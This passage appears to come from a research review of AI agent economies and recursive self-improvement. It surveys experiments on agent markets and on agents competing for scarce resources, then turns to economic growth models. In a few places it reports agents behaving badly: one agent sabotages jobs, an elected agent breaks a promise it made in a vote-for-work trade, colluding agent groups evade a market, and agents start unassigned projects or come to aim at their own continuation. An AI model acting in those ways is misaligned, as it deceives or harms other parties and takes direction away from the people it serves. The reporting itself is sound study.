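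The paper's appendix doesn't specify what this mean averages over. In the science test, the mean and best scores cover several checkpoints during training. If the mathematics scores do too, the mean includes early, barely trained populations and understates the final result. A plot of the training run ends at roughly 57 per cent, which supports this reading. If the mean instead covers separate runs, a typical economy does worse than the single agent.

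The scores by difficulty also cast doubt on the 57.0. At the end of training, the population solved roughly 55 to 70 per cent of problems on each of the three easiest levels and about 20 per cent on the hardest. If the test has equal numbers of problems at each level and the three easiest average 62.5 per cent, an overall score of 57 would require almost 78 per cent on level 4, the second hardest, which is well above the scores on easier problems. The test conditions may also differ, because the 51.9 is the model's officially reported score. Training clearly helped the weak agents a great deal, but the evidence that they overtook the unrestricted model is poor.

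The table shows the results of all five tests. MATH appears twice because the team also used the Gemma 2 9B model.

| Test | Mean | Best or headline result | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama | 43.9% | 57.0% | Single agent 51.9% |
| MATH, Gemma | not given | 45.1% | Single agent 44.3% |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | Single agent 45.0%, debate 50.0%, GEA 50.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | GEA 1.8% mean, 5.0% best |
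| Chip mapping (lower is better) | not given | 39.3 | Single agent 43.1, DOSA 80.2 |
| Cloud data transfer (lower is better) | $673 | $657 | OpenEvolve $930, repeated sampling $999 |

In the financial test, agents answer questions about company filings using four tools, but each agent can use only one. The paper's headline score is 60.0 per cent at the end of training, 10 points higher than two other methods, debate and GEA. In debate, several agents discuss their answers but do not trade or evolve. In GEA, the method from *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience and modify their own code. The test has only 20 questions, so the 10-point lead amounts to two questions. That lead is smaller than the standard error for a score near 50 per cent, which is about 11 points on a test of this size.

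The science test also has 20 questions, so the best scores of 20 and 5 per cent represent four correct answers and one. The mean scores differ in the same direction, but the sample is too small to estimate the advantage precisely.

In chip mapping, agents decide how to arrange the calculations of an image-recognition network on an AI chip. The score is the energy used multiplied by the time taken, averaged over 24 parts of the network, so lower is better. The economy scored about half as much as DOSA, a specialised method that does not use a language model. But a single language-model agent achieved about 91 per cent of that improvement, and the economy's score was 9 per cent lower than the single agent's. The economy's agents repeatedly found a known efficient pattern that nobody had shown them. In one of eight examples, however, the economy's design was about 2.5 times worse than DOSA's.

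The strongest result is in cloud data transfer, where agents edit a program that sends data between regions of several cloud providers. The transfers cost about $1,035 with the original program. With the economy's programs they cost an average of $673 over three attempts, 28 per cent less than with OpenEvolve, which evolves programs using a single coding agent.

The economy's episodes are not equivalent to OpenEvolve's iterations, though Qi and colleagues point out that the economy needed only 30 episodes, while OpenEvolve ran for 300 iterations and took longer. The ten episodes they list average nearly 11 actions each, or about 320 over a full run, and all the agents must also decide whether to act before every action. The team also ran a group of agents without market selection 30 times and kept the best result, which cost $999. If each of those attempts began with the original program,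 part of the economy's lead may come from starting each episode with the previous episode's program.

### Which of the rules matter?

The ablations in the financial test remove one part of the economy at a time.

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No exploitation (changed copies of rich agents) | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No exploration (repaired versions of failed agents) | 26.0% | 40.0% |

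Removing the auction lowers the mean score by 4.5 points, which is less than one question is worth. Removing the repairs halves the mean and leaves the population well below its starting score of 45 per cent. The large effects therefore come from how the system makes new agents, and the contribution of bidding is uncertain. The auction may matter more in longer tasks, where it is harder to tell which agents deserve credit.

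The team varied rent and rewards on MATH. Raising the rent tenfold lowered the mean score from 43.9 to 41.8 per cent. Cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9. The best results fell further, from 57.0 to between 44.0 and 47.0. High rent or low rewards can bankrupt useful agents before they prove themselves, while very high rewards can keep mediocre ones solvent.

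The order of the training problems also matters. Populations that began with easy problems finished at about 57 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent for those that began with hard ones. An early success earns money for the agents that contributed to it and gives the generator something worth copying, whereas agents that fail on hard problems early mostly lose money.

To test whether one agent could take over the market, the researchers also added a financial agent that could use all four tools. Its descendants multiplied briefly after about 11 tasks and then shrank back to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's prompt had filled up with cautions about every part of the job, while the specialists' prompts had become more exact about their own tools. However, the market is not guaranteed to prevent monopoly. Qi and colleagues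 note that a group of colluding agents can survive if it earns enough from outside the group, because payments among its members cancel out.

### Where the aim of improvement sits

None of the agents needs to aim to become more capable. They are prompted to plan a solution, search filings or edit code. The system fixes their bids, so they can't bid strategically, and they don't decide when to produce changed copies of themselves. A capable language model might still think of self-improvement as a means to its task, but the market doesn't depend on that.

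The outer loop, by contrast, is clearly designed to produce improvement. The designers chose the tasks, set a reward for success and had the generator correct failures. In chip mapping, agents earn a reward only when they beat the best design so far, so money enters that economy only through improvement. The financial agents got worse without exploration, which suggests that these deliberate repairs caused much of the improvement. A clearer test would keep the market but replace the repairs with random changes to the prompts. If the population still improved, selection by wealth would explain more of the improvement.

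Agents in Economy of Minds also compete for fewer kinds of resources than in the 1988 proposal. They compete for turns to act and for places in a limited population, but even the most profitable agents cannot use their money to buy processor time, a larger machine or a stronger model. The version in which programs buy hardware would have a feedback loop that Economy of Minds lacks.

### Do the gains speed up later gains?

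The frozen model is one limit on how far the agents can improve. The two MATH populations began 36 and 40 points below the unrestricted versions of their models, and their headline results finished 5 points and 1 point above them. Most of the rise could therefore come from recovering abilities the models already had but couldn't use with short outputs. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that changing only the prompts may restrict growth in tasks that need new skills.

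Prompts can still accumulate useful methods. In the science run, the executor's prompt began with four general instructions. Over five generations it grew to eight, including instructions to check that there are enough equations to determine the unknowns and that the answer satisfies the original equations. Nine of the eleven successful episodes relied on descendants of this one executor. An early success took ten actions by five kinds of agent, while a later one on a different problem took three, apparently because the executor had taken over checks that other agents used to make.

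In cloud data transfer, agents learned to run cheap checks before asking for an expensive evaluation, which could lead to further improvement. Fewer wasted evaluations leave more actions for editing the program, and more successful edits give the generator better examples to copy. In one run, the cost reduction was 1.5 per cent in the first episode, 10.7 per cent in episode 9, 11.9 per cent in episode 15, 26.7 per cent in episode 21 and 36.5 per cent in episode 27. Each episode continued from an already improved program, so we can't tell from the faster gains in later episodes whether the agents had become better at improving it. A comparison like the MetaRSI-v1 test could settle that.

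A prompt generator that became better at repairing agents would be the more direct route to recursion, but the paper reports no such gain. Economy of Minds is bounded self-refinement under the distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, because a fixed outside evaluator defines success. The agents get better at their tasks, and some of their new behaviors may make later progress easier, but nobody has shown that the rate of improvement rises.

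The GEA experiments show why that rate is hard to read from a curve. In a 30-round programming test, *Group-Evolving Agents* used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first 20 rounds and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last 10. Faster progress after the switch could be due to the better model, which came from outside the loop.

### Groups and single models at equal cost

A group of agents usually uses more computing power than one agent, so it should do better even if the way it is organised adds nothing. In one science task, Economy of Minds had 12 agents and took ten actions, which could mean up to 120 decisions about whether to act, in addition to the actions themselves. A single model with the same computing power could attempt the problem many times and compare its answers. *Markets and Computation* had already pointed out that in small enough transactions, the overhead of accounting and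 negotiation outweighs the benefits of a market.

*SAGE* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared social and isolated learning using five agents based on different models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. In the social condition, each agent could read the others' past attempts. In the isolated condition, one agent received as many attempts as the whole group but could read only its own. The tests were a machine-learning research task, a trading game called DrugWars and the board game Splendor.

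Access to others' experience had no confirmed effect in the research task. In DrugWars it helped DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 but harmed Kimi, and the agent that did best alone lost the most. Worse strategies can evidently distract an agent that already has a good one. In Splendor, DeepSeek seemed to learn a strategy against Doubao in particular, since its advantage shrank when the researchers secretly replaced the model playing under Doubao's name. Learning to beat one rival need not make an agent more capable at anything else. The paper's abstract draws the opposite conclusion about the agents, that they improved generally.

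The agents' scores also depended on how much shared history they saw. Averaged over the five agents, DrugWars scores were 28 with no shared history, 39 with the full history and 55 with only the previous winner's game. Copying the richest agent in Economy of Minds filters experience in a similar way. The individual DrugWars results look noisy, though. DeepSeek scored 8.7 with the full history and 15.5 with none, although it had gained from its peers in the main experiment.

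Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, addressed recursion more directly. Each of their agents pursued only its own reward and could use a limited number of tokens to improve its written instructions, copy another agent's instructions or do its task. For improvement to count as "recursive social improvement", agents had to copy and then revise each other's instructions, and the group had to outperform independent learners that used the same total resources. The second condition rules out gains that come only from running more agents.

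The groups met only the first condition. By the end, 83 per cent of the instructions in use among GPT-OSS-120B agents had been revised, copied and then revised again, as had 57 per cent among GLM-5.3-Flash agents. At equal cost, the GPT-OSS groups were 0.14 percentage points more accurate than independent learners (standard error 0.35) and the GLM groups were 0.98 points more accurate (standard error 0.85), so neither difference was reliable. Copying also reduced variety. The five GPT-OSS agents in a group usually ended up with instructions descended from a single early revision, while agents working alone kept nearly five separate lines.

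In a simpler experiment, where GPT-OSS-20B agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown payoffs, the main problem was that agents explored less after copying, so there were fewer discoveries to copy. They usually chose well what to copy, as the copied option was better than anything they had found themselves in 93 per cent of cases. A simple algorithm did benefit from watching others in the same environment. In the experiment with written instructions, Jha and colleagues found that fixed rules for copying came within about one percentage point of the accuracy of independent search while using 76 to 78 per cent fewer learning tokens, although part of the saving came from skipping evaluations. This is mildly encouraging for Economy of Minds, where a rule also decides which agents to copy. But one executor dominated its science run, which looks like the same loss of variety.

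Organising agents well may matter more than these results suggest. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) varied who belonged to a team and whether its members collaborated, conformed or competed. Letting agents evolve rarely helped by itself, but the best arrangements beat a strong agent that evolved alone by up to 25 points. They did so by giving more authority to the most capable member, which also became better than the same model working alone.

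Newer models differ widely in how much they gain from communicating with each other. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) compared runs in which five agents worked in isolation with runs in which they could use a shared message board. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 0.63 in isolation and gained 0.31 with the board. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.1. These three posted between 28 and 35 messages per run. The other eight models posted seven or fewer, and none gained more than 0.023. Messages also take computing time, so the two kinds of run may not have used equal amounts of it. Still, the results suggest that the strongest models may be able to learn from each other even though smaller ones have failed to.

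The team has not yet compared Economy of Minds with alternatives that use the same amount of computation. Qi told John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, that the team plans to spend a fixed amount in three ways and compare the results. It could go into training a better model, into letting a single model compute for longer on every problem, or into adding agents that share the work. The societies so far have had only 10 to 17 agents. Chloe Huangyuan Su, the paper's second author, is interested in letting agents evaluate the rules of their economy and propose better ones. The process that improves the agents could then be improved too, which the present system does not allow, but the agents would have an explicit goal of improving the system they belong to.

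## Language-model agents competing for scarce resources

The market in Economy of Minds was designed so that agents could gain wealth only by helping to finish a task. Most shared resources have no such rule. When several agents need the same server or wireless channel, each tries to use it, and the result depends on how many others try at the same time. Several experiments from 2026 tested what language-model agents do in that situation.

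### Seven agents and one shared resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents share a resource that only C of them can use at once. In each round, an agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If no more than C agents try, those who tried gain a point and the others lose one. If more than C try, the resource overloads and the scores reverse.

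The agents run on early language models (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough for a phone or a car. An agent knows neither C nor the number of its rivals. Its model reads how many agents tried in recent rounds, for example "3, 1, 2, 4", and predicts the next number. The simulation turns the prediction into m, the forecast probability that at most C agents will try. The agent then tries with probability

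pm + (1 − p)(1 − m),

where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five populations, adding variety, learning and groups in different combinations.

| Population | Different models | Learning | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flippers | no | no | no |
| Identical learners | no | yes | no |
| Varied | yes | no | no |
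| Varied learners | yes | yes | no |
| Varied learners in groups | yes | yes | yes |

Learning here means only that agents adjust p in small random steps, while the language models never change. An extra program groups agents with similar dispositions and lets an agent leave a group that serves it badly. The "intelligence" in the title therefore refers to variety, learning and awareness of groups, and none of the five populations has a more capable model than the others.

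When the resource had room for fewer than half the agents, the coin-flippers overloaded it least and the identical learners most. When it had room for clearly more than half, the varied learners almost never overloaded it, with or without groups. The curves for all five populations crossed near C/N = 0.5, where N is the number of agents. Groups reduced overloading under scarcity and increased it under abundance. In a population of 15, they lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at C/N = 0.67. At the scarcest setting, C = 1, the varied learners in groups overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds.

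### The arithmetic of crowding

Agents that reason alike act together as a block. If the blocks act independently of one another, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of their squared sizes. For seven independent agents, that sum is 7 × 1² = 7. In Johnson's runs, the population usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, for a sum of 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. For a single herd of seven, it is 7² = 49. When capacity is small, large swings in demand cause most of the overloads, so independent agents do best, groups do worse and a herd does worst.

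The crossover follows from the size of the groups. The two groups have opposite dispositions, so usually one tries while the other holds back. Demand is then three, or four if the loner joins in, which is within capacity at C = 5 but exceeds it at C = 2. The coin-flippers each try with probability C/7, so their average demand always equals the capacity. By the binomial formula, they overload the resource in 26 per cent of rounds at C = 1 and 36 per cent at C = 5. The more sophisticated agents overload it in 91.5 per cent of rounds at C = 1 and almost none at C = 5. Johnson advises that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run identical cheap software, while seven sharing five chargers would benefit from variety and learning.

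This advice has two caveats. The coin-flippers do well under scarcity partly because Johnson fixed their probability at the level that matches average demand to capacity, whereas the other agents' probabilities depended on their models' forecasts. The low overload under abundance also comes with wasted capacity, since average demand stays at three or four even when there is room for six.

Johnson also reports that some individuals profit while the system fails. At C = 1, agents in groups that followed their models' forecasts won 84.2 per cent of rounds. But an agent wins an overloaded round by holding back, so one that never tried to use the resource would have won 91.5 per cent. Most of these winners evidently got nothing from the resource. This kind of competition rewards agents for avoiding each other and gives them no reason to get better at useful work.

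### Crowding among larger models

Using larger models does not necessarily prevent overloads. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports a similar game with four agents and room for two, in which the agents knew the capacity and the number of players. Large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 in 53.8 per cent. Both did worse than coin flips, which would have caused overloads in 31.25 per cent of rounds. The effect of model size is uncertain, however, because the runs with large and small models may also have differed in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents. Personality made a large difference in a game with three agents and room for one, where a cautious group overloaded the resource in 25 per cent of rounds and an optimistic group in 89 per cent.

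Current models still crowd together, and a more controlled experiment links this to seeing the previous round's requests. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to run on either of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. When agents running on GPT-6 Luna could see the previous round's requests, all 16 chose A. The ten that A rejected then all went to B, and the eight still unserved all went back to A. They had finished eight jobs after two rounds, whereas sending six jobs to A and two to B each round would have finished all 16. Agents that could not see the requests finished sooner.

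In another test, server A had recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. Telling agents how such a recovery could happen made them more willing to try A. Once they saw proof that a request to A had succeeded, the nine remaining agents, all running on Claude Haiku 5.5, chose A. Every agent had used this news correctly, but A could complete only six of their jobs and B sat idle, so a quarter of the total capacity was wasted. Seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. Each agent had a 6 in 9 chance of success at A, while any one of them would have been certain to succeed at B.

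All five models in the study left capacity unused after such news. As a remedy, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number, with no instructions on how to use it. When every agent in a group had a different number, those on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out and completed more jobs than when they all had the same one. The agents were already capable of using both servers but lacked a reason to act differently from one another.

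Crowding wastes a resource for one round, but overuse can also shrink the later supply. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates an energy system in which four copies of one model draw on a shared reserve. The reserve refills according to the logistic equation, so it refills fastest when it is half full. For example, a reserve with a capacity of 100 units and an initial growth rate of 40 per cent a round would gain 10 units when it holds 50, but only 6.4 when it holds 20. The agents had instructions to keep their own electricity running and could not communicate.

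GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when their energy needs did not exceed its fastest refill rate. When they needed 20 per cent more than that, all three drew it down, and within five to seven rounds it fell below the level at which it refills fastest. This left them with less energy. The researchers calculated that even self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. The agents' competition reduced the supply of resources, whereas in a recursive loop gains would increase it.

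### Earning energy to keep running

In the experiments so far, agents could take a resource but could not earn it. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, added work. Five agents on different small models have a budget of energy, and an agent whose energy reaches zero stops running. Every call to a model costs

0.015 × T × √S

units of energy, where T is the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning, and S is its size in billions of parameters. A model with 4 billion parameters that writes 4,000 tokens pays 120 units, and one with 9 billion pays 180.

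Five agents earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions from 13 academic disciplines. A correct answer to an easy, medium or hard question earns 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents that solve the same question split the energy. In each of 30 rounds, the agents first recommend actions to one another. Each then tries a question, donates energy or does nothing. A donation can restart an agent that has run out. The competitive and cooperative conditions differ mainly in the goal given in the prompt. Agents are told to maximise their own energy in the competitive condition and the group's total energy in the cooperative one.

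The researchers tested the effect of scarcity by cutting the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round. The table shows averages over five runs in the competitive condition. An agent with a ratio above 1 earns more than it spends.

| Model | Rounds active, 12 jobs | Rounds active, 6 jobs | Earned per unit spent, 12 jobs | Earned per unit spent, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30 | 30 | 1.39 | 1.48 |
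| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30 | 30 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 30 | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Halving the jobs made little difference to the three small models. Hansen and colleagues suggest this is because a shorter list takes fewer tokens to consider, and agents did spend less energy per round. A simpler explanation is that jobs were still not scarce. Six jobs are enough for five agents, and once the two largest models had dropped out, there were two for each remaining agent. A stricter test would offer fewer jobs than agents.

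Competition favored models that used less energy. The two largest ran out of energy in every competitive run with 12 jobs, partly because the experiment deducted extra energy for model size. Without that deduction, all five models survived, although the two largest still gained the least energy per unit used because they wrote more. The survivors could not copy themselves or use surplus energy to obtain a stronger model, so selection only made the population smaller.

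In the cooperative condition, the small models gave energy away. Gemma donated energy on 29 per cent of its turns, and nearly all donations went to the two largest models, which used energy least efficiently. The donations kept those two models running for longer, but with 12 jobs no agent earned as much energy as it used.

Open hostility was rare. In a further version, an agent could spend 10 units of energy to make a job worthless to everyone. Qwen3-8B did this four times in the competitive condition, and no other agent ever did. The low number is only weak evidence of restraint, because an agent that sabotaged a job used up its turn and could not earn. Agents gave up less by sending messages, and they were less considerate in them. Under competition they more often advised several others to take the same job, which would have split the payment, and some asked rivals for donations.

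Agents in the Energy Society did not accumulate skills or tools from round to round. The models stayed the same, and each agent's own record covered only its last ten rounds. This record helped agents decide which questions to attempt, but gave them no new way to answer one. Without any memory of past rounds, competing agents chose hard jobs in 56.6 per cent of attempts instead of 38.1 per cent, and their results varied more. The Energy Society therefore had scarcity and selection but no way to pass on gains, so it could not have shown recursive improvement however long it ran.

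### Trade without a designed market

Agents might create the missing market themselves. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put six identical agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models into a world where they could work, send messages, vote and transfer energy, but gave them no economic strategy. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day plus a small amount for every model call. In a trial world with no work to do, the agents exchanged 83 messages and transferred no energy.

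The main experiment added three rewarded cybersecurity tasks a day, which six agents had to share. Across 12 such worlds, the agents made 86 transfers, including loans, and many transfers kept an agent from running out of energy. In half of the worlds, an elected leader assigned the tasks, and agents there traded votes for work. One candidate promised another a task in return for support, won, gave the tasks to others and later admitted breaking the promise. In a further set of worlds where energy was purely symbolic, agents almost stopped making transfers but still competed for the tasks.

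Exchange can thus arise without being prescribed, provided that there is paid work and a way to pay, but it did not make these societies grow. Across the 12 worlds, the agents earned 944 units of energy and spent roughly 3,800 on daily charges and model calls. Work covered only about a quarter of their spending, so they lived mostly on the energy they had started with. Zhang and Shang did not test whether the agents became better at the tasks, but an economy that earns less than it spends has no surplus to invest in improvement.

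### The work it takes to be a group

A group of agents may succeed at a task but do it inefficiently. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) compares arrangements by the total work they need, including coordination. In its simplest example, two agents each hold one binary digit and have to report whether the digits differ, which neither can do alone. A single system that holds both digits needs five operations. Two agents with settled roles, where one sends its digit and the other reports, need 13, or 2.6 times as many. Without roles, both agents send and both report, which takes 18 operations.

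Settled roles save work only after the agents have found them. In the two-agent case, choosing roles once takes three extra operations and saves five on every later task. Assigning roles is harder in larger groups where each member suits a different role. Finding the right assignment by trial can take n(n − 1)/2 trials for n members, which is 45 for ten members and 4,950 for a hundred. Replacing k members at once can require another k(k − 1)/2 trials. Competition that keeps removing agents therefore makes the group repeat part of this search each time.

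Measurements on real tasks show the same pattern. Sunehag cites an estimate by Ord, based on OpenAI's results in a computer-security test. Ord estimated that four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same score, and 16 agents needed about four times as many. If the agents share the work equally and run in parallel, four would still finish in about half the time and 16 in about a quarter. A group is therefore better when time matters more than computing power, but a single agent has the advantage when computing power is the scarce resource.

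Improvement is recursive under Sunehag's criterion if each successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. A group that advances faster only because it has more members does not meet this criterion. In the growth equation, the extra members raise c and leave φ unchanged. Progress can still accelerate over time while each improvement takes more total work, as long as the number of workers grows quickly enough.

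Coordination can also give a group aims that its members did not start with, such as keeping itself going. Sunehag points to OpenAI agents that organised joint projects nobody had assigned. Sunehag thinks agents should leave decisions about commitments and priorities to the people they work for.

### Markets that nobody plans

Many separate decisions to use agents could produce a much larger economy of this kind. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify such economies by whether people design them or they emerge as people adopt agents. They also classify them by permeability, meaning how easily money and crises pass between the agent economy and the human one. They expect an unplanned and highly permeable economy by default. Companies are already deploying agents and adopting common standards that let the agents communicate, and no single company or government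 can decide how permeable the resulting economy will be.

Failures in a permeable market could spread beyond it. Tomašev and colleagues compare such a market to high-speed trading and the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated traders apparently set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They also describe a feedback loop in which people with more money can buy better agents, which earn them more money to spend on agents. Early studies suggest that more capable agents do negotiate better deals. The loop doesn't require anyone to want AI to improve itself. But if the extra income comes at the expense of people with weaker agents, the loop concentrates wealth without making agents in general more capable. It would drive improvement only if the buyers' spending led developers to build better agents than they otherwise would have.

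Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing the unplanned market with auctions in which every user starts with the same amount of a special currency. Agents would bid on their users' behalf for computing power, data or priority, and ideally nobody would prefer another user's purchases and leftover money to their own. These auctions divide resources among users, whereas those in Economy of Minds select agents. Prices might relieve the crowding that Ezaki and colleagues observed, since rising bids for the larger server would give some agents a reason to choose the smaller one. Other markets, called "mission economies", would pay agents for contributions to a public goal such as slowing climate change.

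Both kinds of market need supporting institutions. Agents would carry digital credentials that record their past conduct, and laws would define who is liable for the harm a group of agents causes. Automated monitors would watch transactions and freeze suspicious ones, leaving the hardest cases to human experts. A separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for human currencies, would make a crash among agents less likely to spread to the human economy.

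Equal budgets would weaken the feedback loop between wealth and capability but not remove it, because a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly and get more out of what it wins. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend starting with supervised trials on small problems, such as running a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles, so that researchers can see how the agents behave before the markets grow.

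## Division of labour as a source of compounding growth

Auctions and special currencies determine which agents get a scarce resource. Agents can also make the resource go further by dividing their work, and use what they save to run more agents. Suppose that 100 agents each do a little of everything and use 10 units of computing power a day, or 1,000 units in all. If specialising cuts each agent's use to 9 units, the same supply can run 111 agents. The larger group may be able to divide the work more finely. If that cuts each agent's use by another tenth, the supply can run 123 agents, and so on.

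Genewein and colleagues call this process cooperative recursive self-improvement. None of the agents has to aim at becoming more capable, and the firm that runs them may only want more work from its machines. Whether the growth compounds depends on how much later rounds save. If every round saves a tenth, the group grows by 11 per cent each time. If the savings halve from round to round, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the group never grows beyond about 123 agents.

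### How it differs from better designs, knowledge and numbers

Division of labour lets AI agents waste less because each does fewer kinds of work, even if their design and the knowledge available to them stay the same. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with access to every earlier scientific text. AI systems can also improve when somebody gives them better code, chips or training methods, or when they draw on what earlier systems left behind, such as proofs, software tools and records of past attempts. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, reached superhuman play in the second way, by learning from its own games while its design stayed the same.

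Adding agents once does not by itself lead to further growth. A firm that rents twice as many processors can run twice as many agents, but the members of a larger group spend more effort coordinating. Even a steady increase need not be recursive. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the population of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year, but that growth is recursive only to the extent that the agents' own savings or earnings pay for it.

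### Markets that grow because people specialise

Economists described this loop long before anyone applied it to AI. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the size of the market limits the division of labour, since a small village cannot keep a full-time watchmaker busy. Allyn Young argued in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (1928) that the size of the market depends on buying power, which depends on how much people produce. He wrote that "the division of labour depends in large part upon the division of labour", because specialisation raises production, which enlarges the market and supports more specialisation.

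The mechanism works through tools as well as trades. Nobody would make a hammer to drive a single nail, and a factory that builds a hundred cars does best with standard machines. With enough customers, specially designed machines become profitable, and with still more, so does a separate industry to make them. As each industry grows, it buys more from the others. Young thought this could continue with a constant population and no new scientific discoveries, until there were no buyers for extra supply or returns stopped increasing. Sandilands (2000) reads Young as saying that growth is itself a major source of growth.

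Young also expected the process to be slow, because people have to learn new trades and move to new places, capital takes time to accumulate, and some materials are scarce. He thought that even an industrial dictator with perfect knowledge could not fit half a century of ordinary progress into a few years. Retraining would hardly hold back AI agents, because a firm can copy a trained agent as soon as it has a machine to run it on, but building the machines and the power stations would still take time.

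This kind of growth doesn't depend on large firms. In *Specialization and Division of Labor*, Yang and Ng (1998) describe it as a network effect that comes from connecting many different specialists. They also credit Smith with observing that people need not start out different to gain from specialising, since the differences between specialists mostly result from dividing the work. This suggests that AI agents could gain from specialising even when they are copies of one model, as many are.

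### A model of growth from practice and trade

*A Microeconomic Mechanism for Economic Growth* (Yang and Borland, 1991) puts Young's idea into mathematical form. *Empirical Evidence for the Endogenous Growth Generated by Evolution* (Chen, Lin and Yang, 1999) restates the model and corrects a misprint. The model has four main assumptions.

- There are m goods and a larger number of identical people, who each produce and consume. Everyone wants some of every good.
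- A person's output of a good is L^a, where L is the total time that person has spent making it and a is at least 1.
- Anyone who stops making a good forgets how to make it.
- A person who trades n kinds of goods receives only a fraction k/n of each purchase. Transport and other costs of trading use up the rest.

At the start, people have no experience and produce too little to cover the losses from trading, so each makes everything at home (n = 1). Practice gradually raises their output until a little trade becomes worthwhile. Trade lets them concentrate their practice on fewer goods, so their skill grows faster and their output can cover the losses from more trade. Each person aims only to maximise their lifetime consumption, not to make the economy grow.

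While people trade some goods and make others at home, real income grows at the rate

a × k^(1/a) × n^(1 − 2/a) × e^((1 − 2n)/(an)).

Cheaper trade (a higher k) always speeds up growth. More specialisation (a higher n) speeds it up only if (a − 2)n is greater than 1. With a = 1.5, growth slows throughout, even though people specialise more and more. With a = 2.5, it slows until n reaches 2 and would then accelerate. Acceleration therefore requires a to be above 2, which is a demanding assumption because it means that doubling a person's practice more than quadruples their output. Once everyone makes a single good, labour can't be divided any further, and growth slows permanently.

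Another problem, which Chen and colleagues do not discuss, is that their own assumptions rule out the gradual take-off in growth they describe. Their equations give the share of working time that people spend on the good they sell. With ten goods and a = 2.5, this share reaches 100 per cent at n = 2, just when growth should start to accelerate, and would be 120 per cent at n = 3. Growth could still speed up through a sudden jump to complete specialisation, which they also allow for.

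Chen and colleagues tested the model against more than 120 years of income data. The model predicts that the income gap between a country that takes off early and one that takes off late first widens and then narrows, and the data fitted this pattern. But they acknowledge that a rival model, in which growth comes from the size of the economy, also predicts this.

The growth formula does not include population size. A thousand self-sufficient villages grow no faster than one, and gain only when they begin to trade. By the same reasoning, a million copies of an AI model would gain nothing from their numbers if each completed whole tasks alone.

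Two of the assumptions fit AI agents badly, however. A language model does not lose its ability to write code by spending a week translating. When one agent learns something useful, its owner can often copy the new prompt, notes or model weights to all the others, whereas a surgeon's practice improves only that surgeon's skill. Agents therefore have less reason than people to specialise through practice, but they may specialise for other reasons, such as a small model being cheaper to run than a large one, or a single agent being unable to keep track of all the details of a large project.

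### A model of growth from numbers

Numbers do matter in Kremer's model of the long-run growth of the human population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology A improves at a rate proportional to the population p:

(dA/dt)/A = gp,

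where g is each person's research productivity. Land is fixed, and the population grows until income per person has fallen to the level at which growth stops. Better technology therefore means more people. If output is proportional to A × p^α, combining the two parts gives

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α).

People in this model want food and children, and some of them invent things. The acceleration is a side effect.

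Kremer compared the equation with population estimates for 37 periods, beginning a million years ago. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth. For 1700, when there were roughly 610 million people, this relationship implies growth of 0.32 per cent a year, close to the 0.33 per cent calculated from the population estimates. Among societies that had no access to each other's technology, those with larger initial populations also advanced faster. In 1960, three electrical engineers extrapolated a similar equation and concluded, presumably as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

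Population growth slowed after the 1960s. Kremer's explanation is that incomes rose faster than populations could, and richer people chose to have fewer children. There is no obvious equivalent for AI agents, because a firm will keep adding copies as long as each one earns more than it costs.

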